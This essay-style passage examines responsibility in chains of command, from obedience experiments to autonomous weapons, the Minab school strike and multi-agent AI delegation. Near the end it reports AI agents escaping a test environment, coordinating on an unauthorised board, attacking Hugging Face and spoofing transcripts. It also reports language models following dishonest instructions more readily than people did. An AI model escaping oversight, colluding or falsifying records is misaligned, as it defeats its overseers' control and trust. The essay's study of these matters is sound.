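The scanner study used the ratings of 38 of its 40 participants, and the second study used all 48 of its volunteers. In both, intermediaries felt much less responsible than commanders. In the second study, commanders felt more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a person, as one would expect if they could pass some of the responsibility to a human but not to a machine. But the scanner study found almost no difference, so this result needs repeating.

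Intermediaries decided less than commanders did, so an intermediary who rates their responsibility lower, at 56%, may be describing it fairly. To show that a chain of command misleads people about their responsibility, researchers would need to know the right rating, and no experiment can supply that.

Of the 88 people in the two studies, 20 said they had sometimes refused, as intermediaries, to pass on an order to give a shock. This is somewhat more encouraging than Kilham and Mann's results, although refusing is easier when the experimenter is not standing over you and the reward is five cents.

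In the second study, commanders who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks. The correlation was about −0.39, so felt responsibility was associated with about 15% of the variation in the number of shocks. Making people feel more responsible might not change their behaviour, though, because considerate people may both feel more responsible and order fewer shocks.

Nobody in these studies gave the shocks alone, so Caspar and colleagues compared scans of commanders and intermediaries with scans from an earlier experiment in which volunteers had pressed the button themselves. Some brain regions linked with empathy responded more strongly to the victim's pain in the earlier volunteers. Commanders and intermediaries may have shown a weaker response because they were further from the act, but the two groups took part in separate experiments, and activity in a brain region is only indirect evidence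 of what someone feels.

### Where the sense of agency goes

People following orders may have a weaker sense of agency, the feeling that an action is their own doing. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, tested whether the person giving the orders has a correspondingly stronger one. Volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim. Because people may not report such feelings accurately, the experimenters measured them indirectly, by asking volunteers to estimate the time between an act and its result. That interval tends to seem shorter to people when they act voluntarily, so the experimenters treated shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

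By this measure, agents had a weaker sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely. Commanders also had a weaker sense of agency when they gave orders. They did not gain the sense of agency that the agents lost, so it is possible for nobody in a chain of command to feel fully like the author of its actions.

Caspar, Rovai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in people who are used to orders. They scanned 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians, who each acted as both agent and commander. In each role, participants either chose freely whether to give a mild shock or followed orders to give one. The sense of agency was weaker under orders in both roles, and the researchers found no difference between cadets and civilians after correcting for multiple comparisons.

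However, with groups this small, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. Officer cadets are also unusual soldiers because they are trained to take responsibility. In the BIAL Foundation's *Do we feel less moral responsibility when following orders?* (2025), Axel Cleeremans, one of the researchers, notes that an earlier study found a weaker sense of agency in people of low military rank. The result for cadets may therefore not hold for the privates they will command.

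It is also unclear how closely the time estimates relate to responsibility. In the 2022 experiment, commanders and intermediaries gave similar estimates even though their ratings of responsibility were 20 points apart. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), people making moral decisions said they felt less responsible when an AI system advised them, but the indirect measure of agency rose in the morally difficult cases. Evidently, people can feel that they caused an action without feeling responsible for its results, or the reverse.

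### Who gets the blame

When the German airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, passengers noticed that its rival Lufthansa had become much more expensive. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms, but whether they can depends partly on how other people react.

Economists have tested this with small sums of money. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put people in groups of four. The first person could give everyone five points, or give nine each to themselves and a second person and leave the other two with one each. They could also let the second person choose. One of the two who stood to lose could then pay to punish either of the first two. When the first person delegated the choice and the second chose the unequal split, the punishment fell mostly on the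 second.

The punishers thus treated the delegator much as the autonomy doctrine would treat Stringer. Yet the second person gained just as much from the unequal split as the first, so anyone who delegated could guess the likely outcome. The game is stylised, and a victim outside the laboratory might know more about why the first person delegated the choice. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) cites an experiment by Oexl and Grossman in which people shifted blame even to an intermediary who could not have chosen a fair outcome.

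Feier and colleagues compared delegating to a person with delegating to a machine. Their 149 volunteers each solved ten logic puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would count towards a third person's pay. The delegate was another volunteer for 76 of them and, for the other 73, a program that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The third person could raise or cut the decider's pay by up to €4, and had to say in advance what they would do in each case.

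| Who could take over | Result | Average reward for using one's own answers | Average reward for delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Failure | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| A machine | Failure | €0.85 | €1.30 |
| A person | Success | €2.03 | €2.09 |
| A machine | Success | €2.38 | €2.70 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to a machine did about 44 cents better than those who had relied on themselves. Those who had delegated to another person did only 10 cents better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to machines but not to other people.

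The results do not fully support that conclusion. The researchers did not test whether the 44 cents differed reliably from the 10 cents, and the first difference was only just significant. Delegating to a machine also earned 32 cents more after a success, when there was no blame to shift. That gain was not statistically significant, but it could mean that the volunteers just liked the decision to use the program. Every failure was an honest mistake in a puzzle, so the experiment gives little evidence of how people would judge someone who used a machine to do wrong.

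The volunteers do not seem to have expected any advantage from the machine. Some 56% of those who could delegate to it did so, compared with 46% of those who could delegate to a person, and the difference was not significant. People who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were more likely to delegate, whether to a person or to the machine.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues asked people to report the results of die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they made the reports themselves. About 75% were honest when they gave a program explicit rules for reporting. When they only had to set the program's goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

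The people who set a goal never had to write down a lie, or even a rule for lying. They resemble the manager who tells P to "sort it out" and would rather not hear how. The instructions may have contributed to the drop, since people could take a control with "profit" at one end to mean that choosing profit is allowed. The sums were also small, and nobody in the room visibly lost by the cheating. Still, the drop is so large that some of it probably came from being able to leave the dishonest step to something else.

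Köbis and colleagues also asked people and language models to carry out instructions to cheat. The models complied with openly dishonest instructions more often than the people did. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may comply more or less often. But a person who balks at an instruction is a safeguard, and replacing that person with a compliant program removes it, even if unintentionally.

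### Somebody to look at the whole

People remain just as responsible for their actions when they feel less responsible. The experimenter's offer to take responsibility for the learner did not reduce Prozi's own responsibility, because Prozi could still hear the learner and could still stop.

The feeling still matters to anyone who designs a chain of command. If each person expects the next to worry about the result, the planner cannot count on A or B to notice that their parts clash, even if both are decent people and one has some reason to suspect it. Someone therefore needs the explicit job of considering what the parts will do together, and the authority to stop the work.

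Milgram's results give some reason to think that one person's refusal can spread. When two actors posing as fellow teachers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to 450 volts. A safety officer might not have the same effect, since the actors were equals doing the same job as the volunteers. But the result suggests that whoever checks the schedule should be able to tell A and B directly that something is wrong, as well as report it to P.

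## Commanders, designers and weapons that select their own targets

In most of the cases so far, a person took the last step. A could have left the valve shut, and Omar could have put the gun down. An autonomous weapon can find, identify and attack a target without further human involvement once somebody has programmed and activated it. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Seumas Miller (2025) cites a UN report that a Turkish drone attacked soldiers in Libya this way in 2020.

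If a weapon that selects its own targets kills the wrong people, the weapon made the last decision, but there is no point in blaming it. Such weapons are therefore the hardest case for the coverage claim, which requires some individual to be responsible.

### Running out of candidates

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Himmelreich illustrates it with a drone whose commander orders it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. A column of enemy soldiers signals that it wants to surrender, but the drone misclassifies the soldiers and bombs them. The argument that nobody is responsible eliminates the candidates one at a time:

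1. People are responsible only for outcomes that they controlled.
2. The designers did not control the bombing, because they could not settle in advance what the drone would choose to attack.
3. The commander did not control it either, because the drone chose the target.
4. The drone chose the target, but it is not a moral agent and so cannot be responsible.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. So nobody is responsible for the bombing, although a human pilot who did the same thing would be.

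Sparrow thinks that a war cannot be just unless somebody is responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use these weapons. The argument depends mainly on what counts as control. One could question the fifth step by holding politicians, manufacturers or testers responsible, but they could all give the same excuse as the commander.

Sparrow accepts that unpredictability alone does not excuse a commander. An officer who orders a long-range shot is still responsible if the shell lands in the wrong place. The commander can be excused only because the weapon made its own choice. The weapon must therefore be enough of an agent for its choice to relieve the commander of responsibility for the deaths, but not enough of one to take the blame itself. Under the autonomy doctrine, Omar's decision relieves Stringer because Omar is free and answers for what he does, so it is hard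 to see why a choice that nobody answers for should relieve anyone.

### What an order controls

Himmelreich accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, and replies that the commander has enough of it. On Himmelreich's definition, a person controls whether an outcome *x* occurs if:

1. There is an order that the person can give.
2. If the person gave it, *x* would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
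3. If the person did not give it, *x* would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

An "order" here can be a mission file that the weapon reads. The reference to similar situations rules out flukes, so a man who tells the rain to stop a moment before it stops does not control the weather. People can control outcomes they bring about by mistake, because the definition does not require *x* to be what the person wanted.

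Himmelreich tests the definition on two cases. In the first, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time, and it does. A reliable weapon would bomb the compound whenever the commander gave this order and never without it. The commander therefore controls the bombing, so it is false that commanders never control what autonomous weapons do.

In the second case, the commander orders the weapon to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and does not stay in contact with it. The weapon finds a target that it can attack only immediately, and attacks. The target turns out to be legitimate. This commander does not control whether the weapon bombs that target, because in similar situations it would have bombed a different one, or none. But the commander does control whether it goes out at all. Himmelreich therefore distinguishes two outcomes:

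- **Outcome A:** the weapon goes out and bombs this particular target.
- **Outcome B:** the weapon goes out and bombs some target or no target.

The commander controls B but not A, and the same is true when the drone bombs the surrendering soldiers. Himmelreich calls B a "probabilistic outcome" and concludes that a commander can be responsible for the risk of a wrongful bombing without controlling the bombing itself.

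But any weapon that goes out will bomb either something or nothing, so outcome B amounts to "the weapon goes out", and Sparrow never denied that commanders control that. The reply works better if we describe the outcome as a specific danger. Suppose the weapon, once sent, has a one-in-fifty chance of attacking people it should not attack in this region. The chance is zero if the commander doesn't give the order, so it depends on the order just as the bombing of the compound did.

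The definition also relies on Himmelreich's assumption that only one commander is in charge of each area. If a second commander would have sent an identical weapon over the same region anyway, the danger no longer depends on the first commander's order, which is the old excuse that somebody else would have done it. However, Himmelreich offers the definition as only one way of having control, so a commander who doesn't meet it may still have control in another way.

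### Three claims that cannot all be true

Most people would say the commander is responsible for the deaths of these soldiers, not just for endangering people in the region. Himmelreich argues that this conflicts with two other claims, so at least one of the three must be false.

| Claim | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| The commander does not control this particular bombing | Philosophers who define control less strictly, such as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza |
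| Responsibility requires control | Philosophers who think people can be responsible for how things happen to turn out, for whatever reflects their judgments, or for whatever they can trace to an earlier choice of their own |
| The commander is responsible for this particular bombing | Himmelreich |

Each row describes a way to avoid the responsibility gap. Himmelreich chooses the last one because it concedes the most to Sparrow, keeping both the strict definition of control and the principle that responsibility requires control.

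To make this easier to accept, Himmelreich describes a killer with two victims and a machine that kills exactly one of them at random. The killer starts the machine, and it kills the first victim. The killer did not control which victim would die, but is undeniably responsible for the death. Himmelreich thinks this responsibility rests on the killer's control over whether one of the two dies, and that this may be all we mean when we call the killer responsible for the first victim's death.

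The killer, however, wanted somebody to die, while the commander hoped to hit only legitimate targets. Himmelreich therefore adds the example of a failed rescue. An injured climber will die without help, and the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers on an attempt that everyone knows is risky. The climber and one of the rangers die. The team leader wanted to save a life but still has to answer for the decision to attempt the rescue. Whether the leader is also to blame depends on factors such as the evidence available at the time and the duties of the job.

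The drone case differs from both. The machine was certain to kill someone, but the drone might have harmed nobody. In the rescue, the climber stood to gain and the rangers knew the danger. The soldiers in the column had nothing to gain from the patrol, so its commander owes them a better justification than the head of the rescue team owes the ranger's family.

### Whether answering for a risk is enough

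Suppose fifty commanders each send out an identical weapon with a one-in-fifty chance of attacking the wrong people, and one weapon bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. On Himmelreich's account, the commander of that weapon is responsible for the same thing as the other 49, but the families of the dead would probably want to speak to that commander in particular.

They would mostly ask about the risk, including why the commander sent the weapon, how often it made such mistakes, and whether there was a safer way to patrol the region. The other 49 could answer those questions just as well. But an apology for endangering people in the region would sound like an insult to someone whose brother was in the column. The law also often holds people responsible only if harm occurs, as Article 28 of the Rome Statute does.

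In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen are equally to blame although only one has live bullets. This suggests how to explain both reactions. All fifty commanders may be equally to blame for the risk they took, while one of them is also responsible for fifty or a hundred deaths.

Himmelreich's strict definition of control also raises a problem for ordinary killings. Stringer's shot had an 80% chance of killing Mouzone. Because Mouzone survives in one similar situation out of five, Stringer does not control whether Mouzone dies under this definition. On Himmelreich's view, Stringer would then be responsible only for endangering him. If that is wrong, either control requires less than this definition says or people can be responsible for more than they control. In either case, the commander may also be responsible for the particular bombing, and the responsibility gap argument fails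 for a simpler reason than the one Himmelreich gives.

The most natural solution is to trace responsibility for the bombing back to the order, as Kaiserman traces responsibility for a doctor's harmful mistake back to a skipped training session. A commander who sends out a weapon with a known tendency to misread surrenders seems to be in the doctor's position. But this works only if the commander could have known about the tendency.

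### What the commander could have known

Himmelreich doesn't try to settle what a commander must know, but expects most commanders to know enough. The standard rises with the stakes and with the duties of the role. No soldier or weapon is perfect at telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, and any commander can foresee that. Armies also test new weapons and will normally tell commanders how likely the weapons are to malfunction.

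Every weapon will sometimes cause mistakes, and careful and reckless commanders alike can foresee that. Under Thompson's standard, responsibility depends on whether the commander should have expected this kind of mistake. If the army tested the drone only against vehicles and armed men, the commander may have a failure rate that is accurate for those targets but does not cover surrenders. The testers should then explain why they left surrenders out. If the manufacturer knew about the weakness and did not disclose it, the manufacturer has more to answer for than the commander.

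Ignorance therefore tends to shift the blame to someone else in the chain. The gap returns only if nobody who designed, tested, bought or deployed the weapon could reasonably have expected the failure. That might be true the first time the weapon attacks a column of surrendering soldiers, but it would be hard to believe the second time.

Himmelreich applies the same reasoning to a weapon that attacks people it has correctly identified as illegitimate targets. The commander also takes that risk by deploying it. This risk may be harder to foresee, though, because testing how well a weapon recognises a white flag does not show whether it will ignore one.

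Himmelreich also leaves open how unlikely an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk the commander took, and what changes when the weapon belongs to a large organisation in which many people share the decisions.

### Designers, analysts and operators

Seumas Miller starts from the organisation, using the example of a soldier who sees a man digging in the distance and suspects that he is burying a bomb. A drone films the man from several angles, and analysts confirm that he is. Their commander gives the order, and an operator fires the drone's weapon. On Miller's theory of joint action, all of them killed the man together and are jointly responsible for his death, including those who supplied only information.

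The analyst and the operator share the aim that the man should die if, and only if, he is known to be burying a bomb. If programs replaced them, neither program would have this aim. One would be programmed to classify images, and the other to fire at whatever the first had classified as a target. The people who set up and deployed the system would have to make sure that it killed the man only if he was known to be burying a bomb.

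Seumas Miller holds that anyone who decided to deploy a weapon they knew, or should have known, was dangerously unpredictable is responsible for the resulting harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. This position is bolder than the one in the earlier paper with Feltes, but the responsibility is less joint than it sounds. Each party is responsible because of what they knew or should have known, and the designers and the commander never shared the aim of bombing a surrendering column, so this looks like several separate cases of carelessness.

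The more useful part of Seumas Miller's account is the practical point that armies can close responsibility gaps by designing roles in advance, so that particular people have a duty to check targets or stop an attack. What we can expect of those people depends on how far they can intervene in the weapon's operation.

| What people can do | Who answers for a wrongful attack, on Seumas Miller's account |
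|---|---|
| An analyst checks each suggested target, a commander gives the order and an operator starts the attack | All three |
| The weapon attacks after a delay, which leaves time to judge each target and override it | The commanders who deployed it, and whoever should have overridden it |
| There are too many attackers to judge one by one, but someone can stop the whole engagement | The commanders who deployed it, and whoever should have stopped it |
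| There is one attacker with civilians nearby, and no time for an informed judgment | The commanders who chose to deploy it |
| Nobody can intervene once the weapon is active | Armies should not use such a weapon |

A stop button gives an operator little alternative if they have only two seconds to decide whether to press it. The fourth row matters because that operator may still look like the obvious person to blame. For the last row, Seumas Miller finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon that nobody can override. One possible reason is that constant radio contact makes a weapon easier for the enemy to detect or jam.

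Another response is to hold a group responsible even if none of its members is. Isaac Taylor's *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explores collective responsibility as an answer to the gap. An army has orders, procedures and committee votes, so anyone who accepts that Pettit's pay-cut committee can be to blame has some reason to accept that an army can be too. Something would then be responsible for the bombing, but the coverage claim would still fail because it requires an individual. The families might also be left with an apology from a ministry and nobody to question.

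In a reply to Taylor, Wood (2024) argues that talk of autonomy is misleading and that, in almost all cases, one or more people are "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. This correction is sensible, since people decide to deploy the weapons. It also counts against the division claim, because the person who deployed the weapon is still answerable for something when no person performs the last subtask.

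But holding a commander responsible for "everything that follows" goes too far. As with the inquiries in Bemba's case, a commander should not automatically be held responsible for defects in weapons tests that other people ran. An army can also find out who made the decision by looking up who signed the order, but a survivor usually cannot.

*A Moral Bind?* (2023) objects that real militaries have weak incentives to hold their commanders accountable. An army that punishes a commander has to admit what happened, and may lose an experienced officer. My Lai, which led to a single conviction, fits this pattern. The objection weakens Seumas Miller's remedy, because the military would have to enforce these carefully designed roles and would be embarrassed by doing so. It does not show that nobody is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people.

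### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month.

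The number of deaths is uncertain. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, while Iranian officials have said that more than 175 children and teachers died. Archived copies of its website show that the school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

The Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry by 26 November. Reuters reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found American forces likely responsible. Shalev (2026) says in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, acknowledged in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In June, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us."

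The UN mission published its findings in September. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not gone astray while targeting the compound next door. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The finding is not legally binding, and the White House rejected it.

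Most of what the public knows about how the school became a target comes from news reports based on unnamed sources. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the most detailed report, by Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the internal review. If those people are right, several layers of the system failed.

| Layer | What reportedly happened | What an inquiry would need to ask |
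|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility | Who was supposed to update the records? |
| Software | Maven included the site among its recommended targets | Did anyone design it to flag old records? |
| Targeting staff | Some of them trusted Maven's recommendations too much | How long did they have for each target? |
| Civilian-harm specialists | They did not assess the site before the strike | Who decided on the staff cuts and changes to the team's role? |
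| Commander | The public does not know who approved the strike | What did that person know about the quality of the target list? |

Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the military was late updating its satellite images. O'Connor mentions reports of ignored warnings. David Petraeus, a retired American general, has said he believes a human made the final decision.

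### Who might answer for the strike

On this evidence, Minab was not a responsibility gap. Bloomberg described Maven as informing people's decisions, not ordering or carrying out the attack, which puts the strike in the first row of Seumas Miller's possibilities. It looks more like the problem of many hands with a machine added. The machine may have made the problem worse by giving each person a reason to assume the checking had already been done. The captains near the *Vincennes* kept quiet for a similar reason.

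On Himmelreich's definition, the strike resembles the order to bomb a particular compound. Whoever ordered missiles to that building controlled whether they hit it. Mistaking it for a military building does not change this, because people can control what they do by mistake. That leaves the knowledge condition, on which the officers involved have a weak excuse, because they should have looked the building up online before it was targeted with two cruise missiles.

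The UN mission reached a similar conclusion. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as finding that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States acted with recklessness. But this finding is about a state, not any particular officer, and it is possible that no individual was reckless enough to be convicted.

The people who set the pace of the campaign are more like the commander who sends a weapon on patrol, because they chose a risk rather than a particular building. If only one recommendation in a thousand rested on an outdated record and nobody caught the mistakes, 13,000 strikes would include about 13 mistaken ones on average. The real error rate is not public, but anyone who approved strikes on this scale could have expected a mistaken strike like the one in Minab, even without knowing where it would happen.

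This also affects how much blame the targeting staff deserve. Seumas Miller says analysts must resist relying too much on a machine's selections. Bloomberg's sources said work on target lists that took hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, warned that operators have very little time to review each target. An analyst who could have checked a record but did not bother has little excuse. If there was no time to check, the analyst is less to blame and whoever set the timetable has more to explain.

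The designers could say that they built what the military ordered. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. That defence would shift part of the blame to the military, though a company that sells targeting software could presumably foresee the need to protect schools without being asked.

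The missing assessment by civilian-harm specialists may be the clearest fault, if Bloomberg's account is correct. The military already employed people to ask the question that nobody asked about the school. Whoever reduced their numbers or their role arranged for there to be no check, which is a planner's fault even if that person never saw a target list.

The identifiable human Wood refers to probably exists in this case, and the Pentagon probably knows who it is. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, an investigation that began in March included interviews with service members involved in the strike. In July, more than two dozen senators demanded the findings within a week. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold them back until after the elections on 3 November. *A Moral Bind?* would lead one to expect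 this delay, although Cooper had described the inquiry as "complex", and some of the delay may have an innocent explanation.

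## AI agents that assign work to other agents

In one version of the river case, a program picked the night, but people had already decided what the two jobs were. AI agents can now decide how to divide a task too. An AI agent is, roughly, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents, its sub-agents. If an orchestrator divides the work badly, the planner is a machine, so one could argue for a responsibility gap in planning, much as Sparrow argued for one in killing.

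### One request, six layers

Suppose the chemical plant rents an AI maintenance assistant from a software company, which built it on a model from an AI developer. The plant's manager types, "Empty the solvent tank and get the treatment unit serviced by Friday." The assistant's orchestrator starts two sub-agents, one to open the drain valve through the plant's control system and one to switch off the unit and book a technician. A night supervisor has to approve each step on a screen.

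| Layer | What it chooses | What it knows | How it can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the plant's manager) | The goal, and whether to use the assistant | The plant, but probably not the plan | Cancel the request |
| Deploying company | The model, its tools and which steps need approval | How the assistant usually behaves | Remove a tool or shut down the service |
| Model developer | The training and built-in safeguards | How the model behaved in tests | Block some kinds of action, or cut off access |
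| Orchestrator | The subtasks, their timing and which agent does each | Both subtasks, and whatever the sub-agents report | Cancel a subtask |
| Sub-agents | How to do one subtask | Their own instructions | Refuse, or report a problem |
| Human reviewer (the night supervisor) | Whether to approve a step | What the screen shows | Withhold approval |

P chose the night, could compare the two jobs and could telephone A. When AI agents assign the work, the orchestrator chooses the timing and is the only layer certain to see both jobs, but it is a doubtful target for blame. The people above and beside it can each do only some of what P could.

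Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, give the user three jobs: starting the task, clarifying it and approving actions that need a human's permission. They also argue that developers concentrate too much on individual models and overlook behaviour that emerges when agents interact. In the plant, for example, a developer could test the draining agent and the servicing agent separately for a year and find nothing wrong with either.

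An article on AIhub calls the result an "accountability vacuum" and gives three causes. Nobody controls every link in the chain, agents act faster than people can intervene, and laws and norms have gaps because they were written for decisions that humans make one after another. The first cause is a weak excuse, since P did not control every link either. Speed is a better excuse, because a night supervisor who has two seconds to approve a step is in the same position as an operator who has two seconds to stop a weapon.

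The people who set up the assistant had much longer. Somebody at the software company let one orchestrator control both the valve and the unit, with no rule against using them together. By Thompson's standard, that person should have expected an orchestrator to schedule clashing jobs eventually. The law is less clear about who would pay. *Governing AI Agents* lists liability among five unresolved issues, because there is no settled way to allocate responsibility among the companies involved.

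### Passing authority down a chain

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose rules for chains in which agents hire other agents, or people. The three researchers, from Google DeepMind, hold that delegating a task means passing on authority and accountability along with the work. In outline, their scheme works like this:

1. The delegating agent divides the task until it can check the result of every part.
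2. It gives each agent only the permissions that its part requires. An agent that passes on some of its work passes on fewer permissions still.
3. Each agent checks the work of any agent it hired and sends a signed report up the chain.
4. The agent above checks both the work and the signed reports.
5. If the work fails, each agent answers to whoever hired it for the whole of its task, including the parts it gave to others.

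Under the fifth rule, agents "cannot absolve themselves of accountability by blaming subcontractors". English law imposes this kind of responsibility only in special cases, such as schools. Tomašev and colleagues make it the general rule. By the same reasoning, the board member who passed a review to a student remained accountable for it.

A user cannot reasonably inspect the tenth agent in a chain. One proposed remedy is a "liability firebreak", a point at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. A firebreak would make most sense before an irreversible action, such as opening the drain valve.

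Agents may also carry out any instruction that does not trigger a safety filter. In a long chain, each agent may then become an "unthinking router", like the foreman who reads the schedule aloud. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that are permissible but ambiguous. For example, the servicing agent might ask whether anything is due to flow through the unit that night.

The scheme's weakness is its first rule, because it may be possible to check every part of a task without being able to check the whole. The draining agent passes because the tank is empty, and the servicing agent passes because a technician has serviced the unit. Somebody also has to check the overall result, but they will check it against what the manager asked for, and the manager did not mention the river.

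It is also unclear what it means for an agent to be liable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put down a deposit, which they lose if their work fails. But an agent has only the money that someone gives it, so its owner bears the penalty. That could work well in a market where different companies own the agents. If the orchestrator and its sub-agents all belong to one company, however, that company would be enforcing the chain of contracts against itself.

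### A supervisor made of software

Some systems already separate the agent that does a subtask from the agent that supervises it. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system in which each subtask has a "responsible agent", which does the work and corrects it, and a "supervising agent", which remains accountable for the larger goal. The supervising agent states in advance what counts as an acceptable result, and normally reviews the work.

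A subtask may start only if every result it needs meets the stated conditions and has the reviewer's approval. When the reviewer catches a mistake, the result goes back for correction, and the agents that need it keep waiting.

If the plan required confirmation that the unit will stay on before draining, this rule would hold the solvent back. However, AutoSwarm lets subtasks run at the same time if nothing connects them. A supervisor that left out the connection would produce the plan that poisons the river, *d & s*, and every review could still succeed.

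Review does seem to improve the work. Li and colleagues tested the system on 117 crafting puzzles from a simulation of the game Minecraft:

| Arrangement | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| AutoSwarm | 87 of 117 |
| AutoSwarm without stated requirements for each result | 82 of 117 |
| AutoSwarm without supervisory review | 72 of 117 |
| A single agent | 71 of 117 |
| One coordinator and three other agents | 57 of 117 |

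Each arrangement was tried only once, so small differences may be luck. But without review, the team did hardly better than one agent alone, and the last row suggests that putting an agent in charge is not enough.

So software can do a supervisor's work, but this does not settle whether it can be accountable, and so properly face questions, blame and sanctions. A supervising agent can explain its actions, though the explanation may not be a true account of why it acted. A company can restrict the agent, lower its reputation score or switch it off, but this alone does not hold the agent to account, just as replacing a faulty valve does not hold the valve to account. An agent trained to protect its reputation might respond to sanctions much as people do and become more careful, but this would not show that it understands why people downstream are angry.

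AutoSwarm therefore uses "accountability" to mean something closer to responsibility for a task, as Royakkers and colleagues define it. The label identifies which agent must ensure that a goal is met. This helps people find out what went wrong, and they can then ask who decided that this agent's approval was enough.

The label has limits even as a record. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) notes that a log can contain enough to replay a decision but too little to judge it. At the plant, the log might show that the orchestrator sent both commands at ten o'clock, but not whether anyone had told it where the water goes. Solozobov lists six kinds of information that an investigator needs about a decision. Simple rule-based programs supply five of them automatically, while systems of AI agents supply none completely, because delegation scatters the decisions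 and the evidence across agents. Solozobov based these ratings on an analysis of how such systems work, not on measurements of actual logs.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Researchers have measured how well software can read the log of a failed run and identify the agent and the step that caused the failure. Most of them use a benchmark called Who&When, for which experts labelled failed runs by hand. The target is the "decisive error". If a run has steps 1 to *L*, the decisive step is

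*i*\* = the smallest *i* such that correcting step *i* would have made the run succeed

and the agent that acted at that step is the one at fault.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best recent results. The method traces how an error spreads through the log, selects up to four suspected causes, and uses a language model to judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

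| | 58 runs by a hand-designed team of agents | 126 runs by automatically assembled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right agent | 74% | 67% |
| Found the right step | 33% | 50% |
| Right agent by random guessing | 12% | 29% |
| Right step by random guessing | 4% | 19% |

These figures are for GPT-4o, now an old model. The method found the right step less often with three newer open-weight models, but the strongest current models might do better.

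Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step where it went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. The step usually matters more to somebody repairing the system. A method that finds the right step a third or half of the time can suggest where to look first, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who pays.

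Tracing information to its source can also miss the agent that introduced an error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find which birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. One step correctly gave Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the others carried the mistake into the final answer. Tracing the information back leads past the agent that made the mistake to the step that got it right. Guo and colleagues therefore check how each agent used what it received. In tests on four sets of failed runs, adding these checks modestly raised accuracy at finding the faulty step, by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

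The benchmark's definition also affects whether planners are blamed. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives A, B and P the same score for the poisoned river, but Who&When counts only the earliest step whose correction would have helped, which here would be the schedule. Liao and colleagues go further and give their program preset rules for choosing between the planner and the agent that carried out the plan. A finding that the orchestrator is at fault may therefore partly reflect a rule written beforehand.

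All these methods assume that the log is genuine. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have stayed isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and 7% of the transcripts METR examined were "spoofed". Searching for one decisive step seems badly suited to such a case. The people who ran the agents could still explain why the agents could reach each other.

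### What the user agreed to

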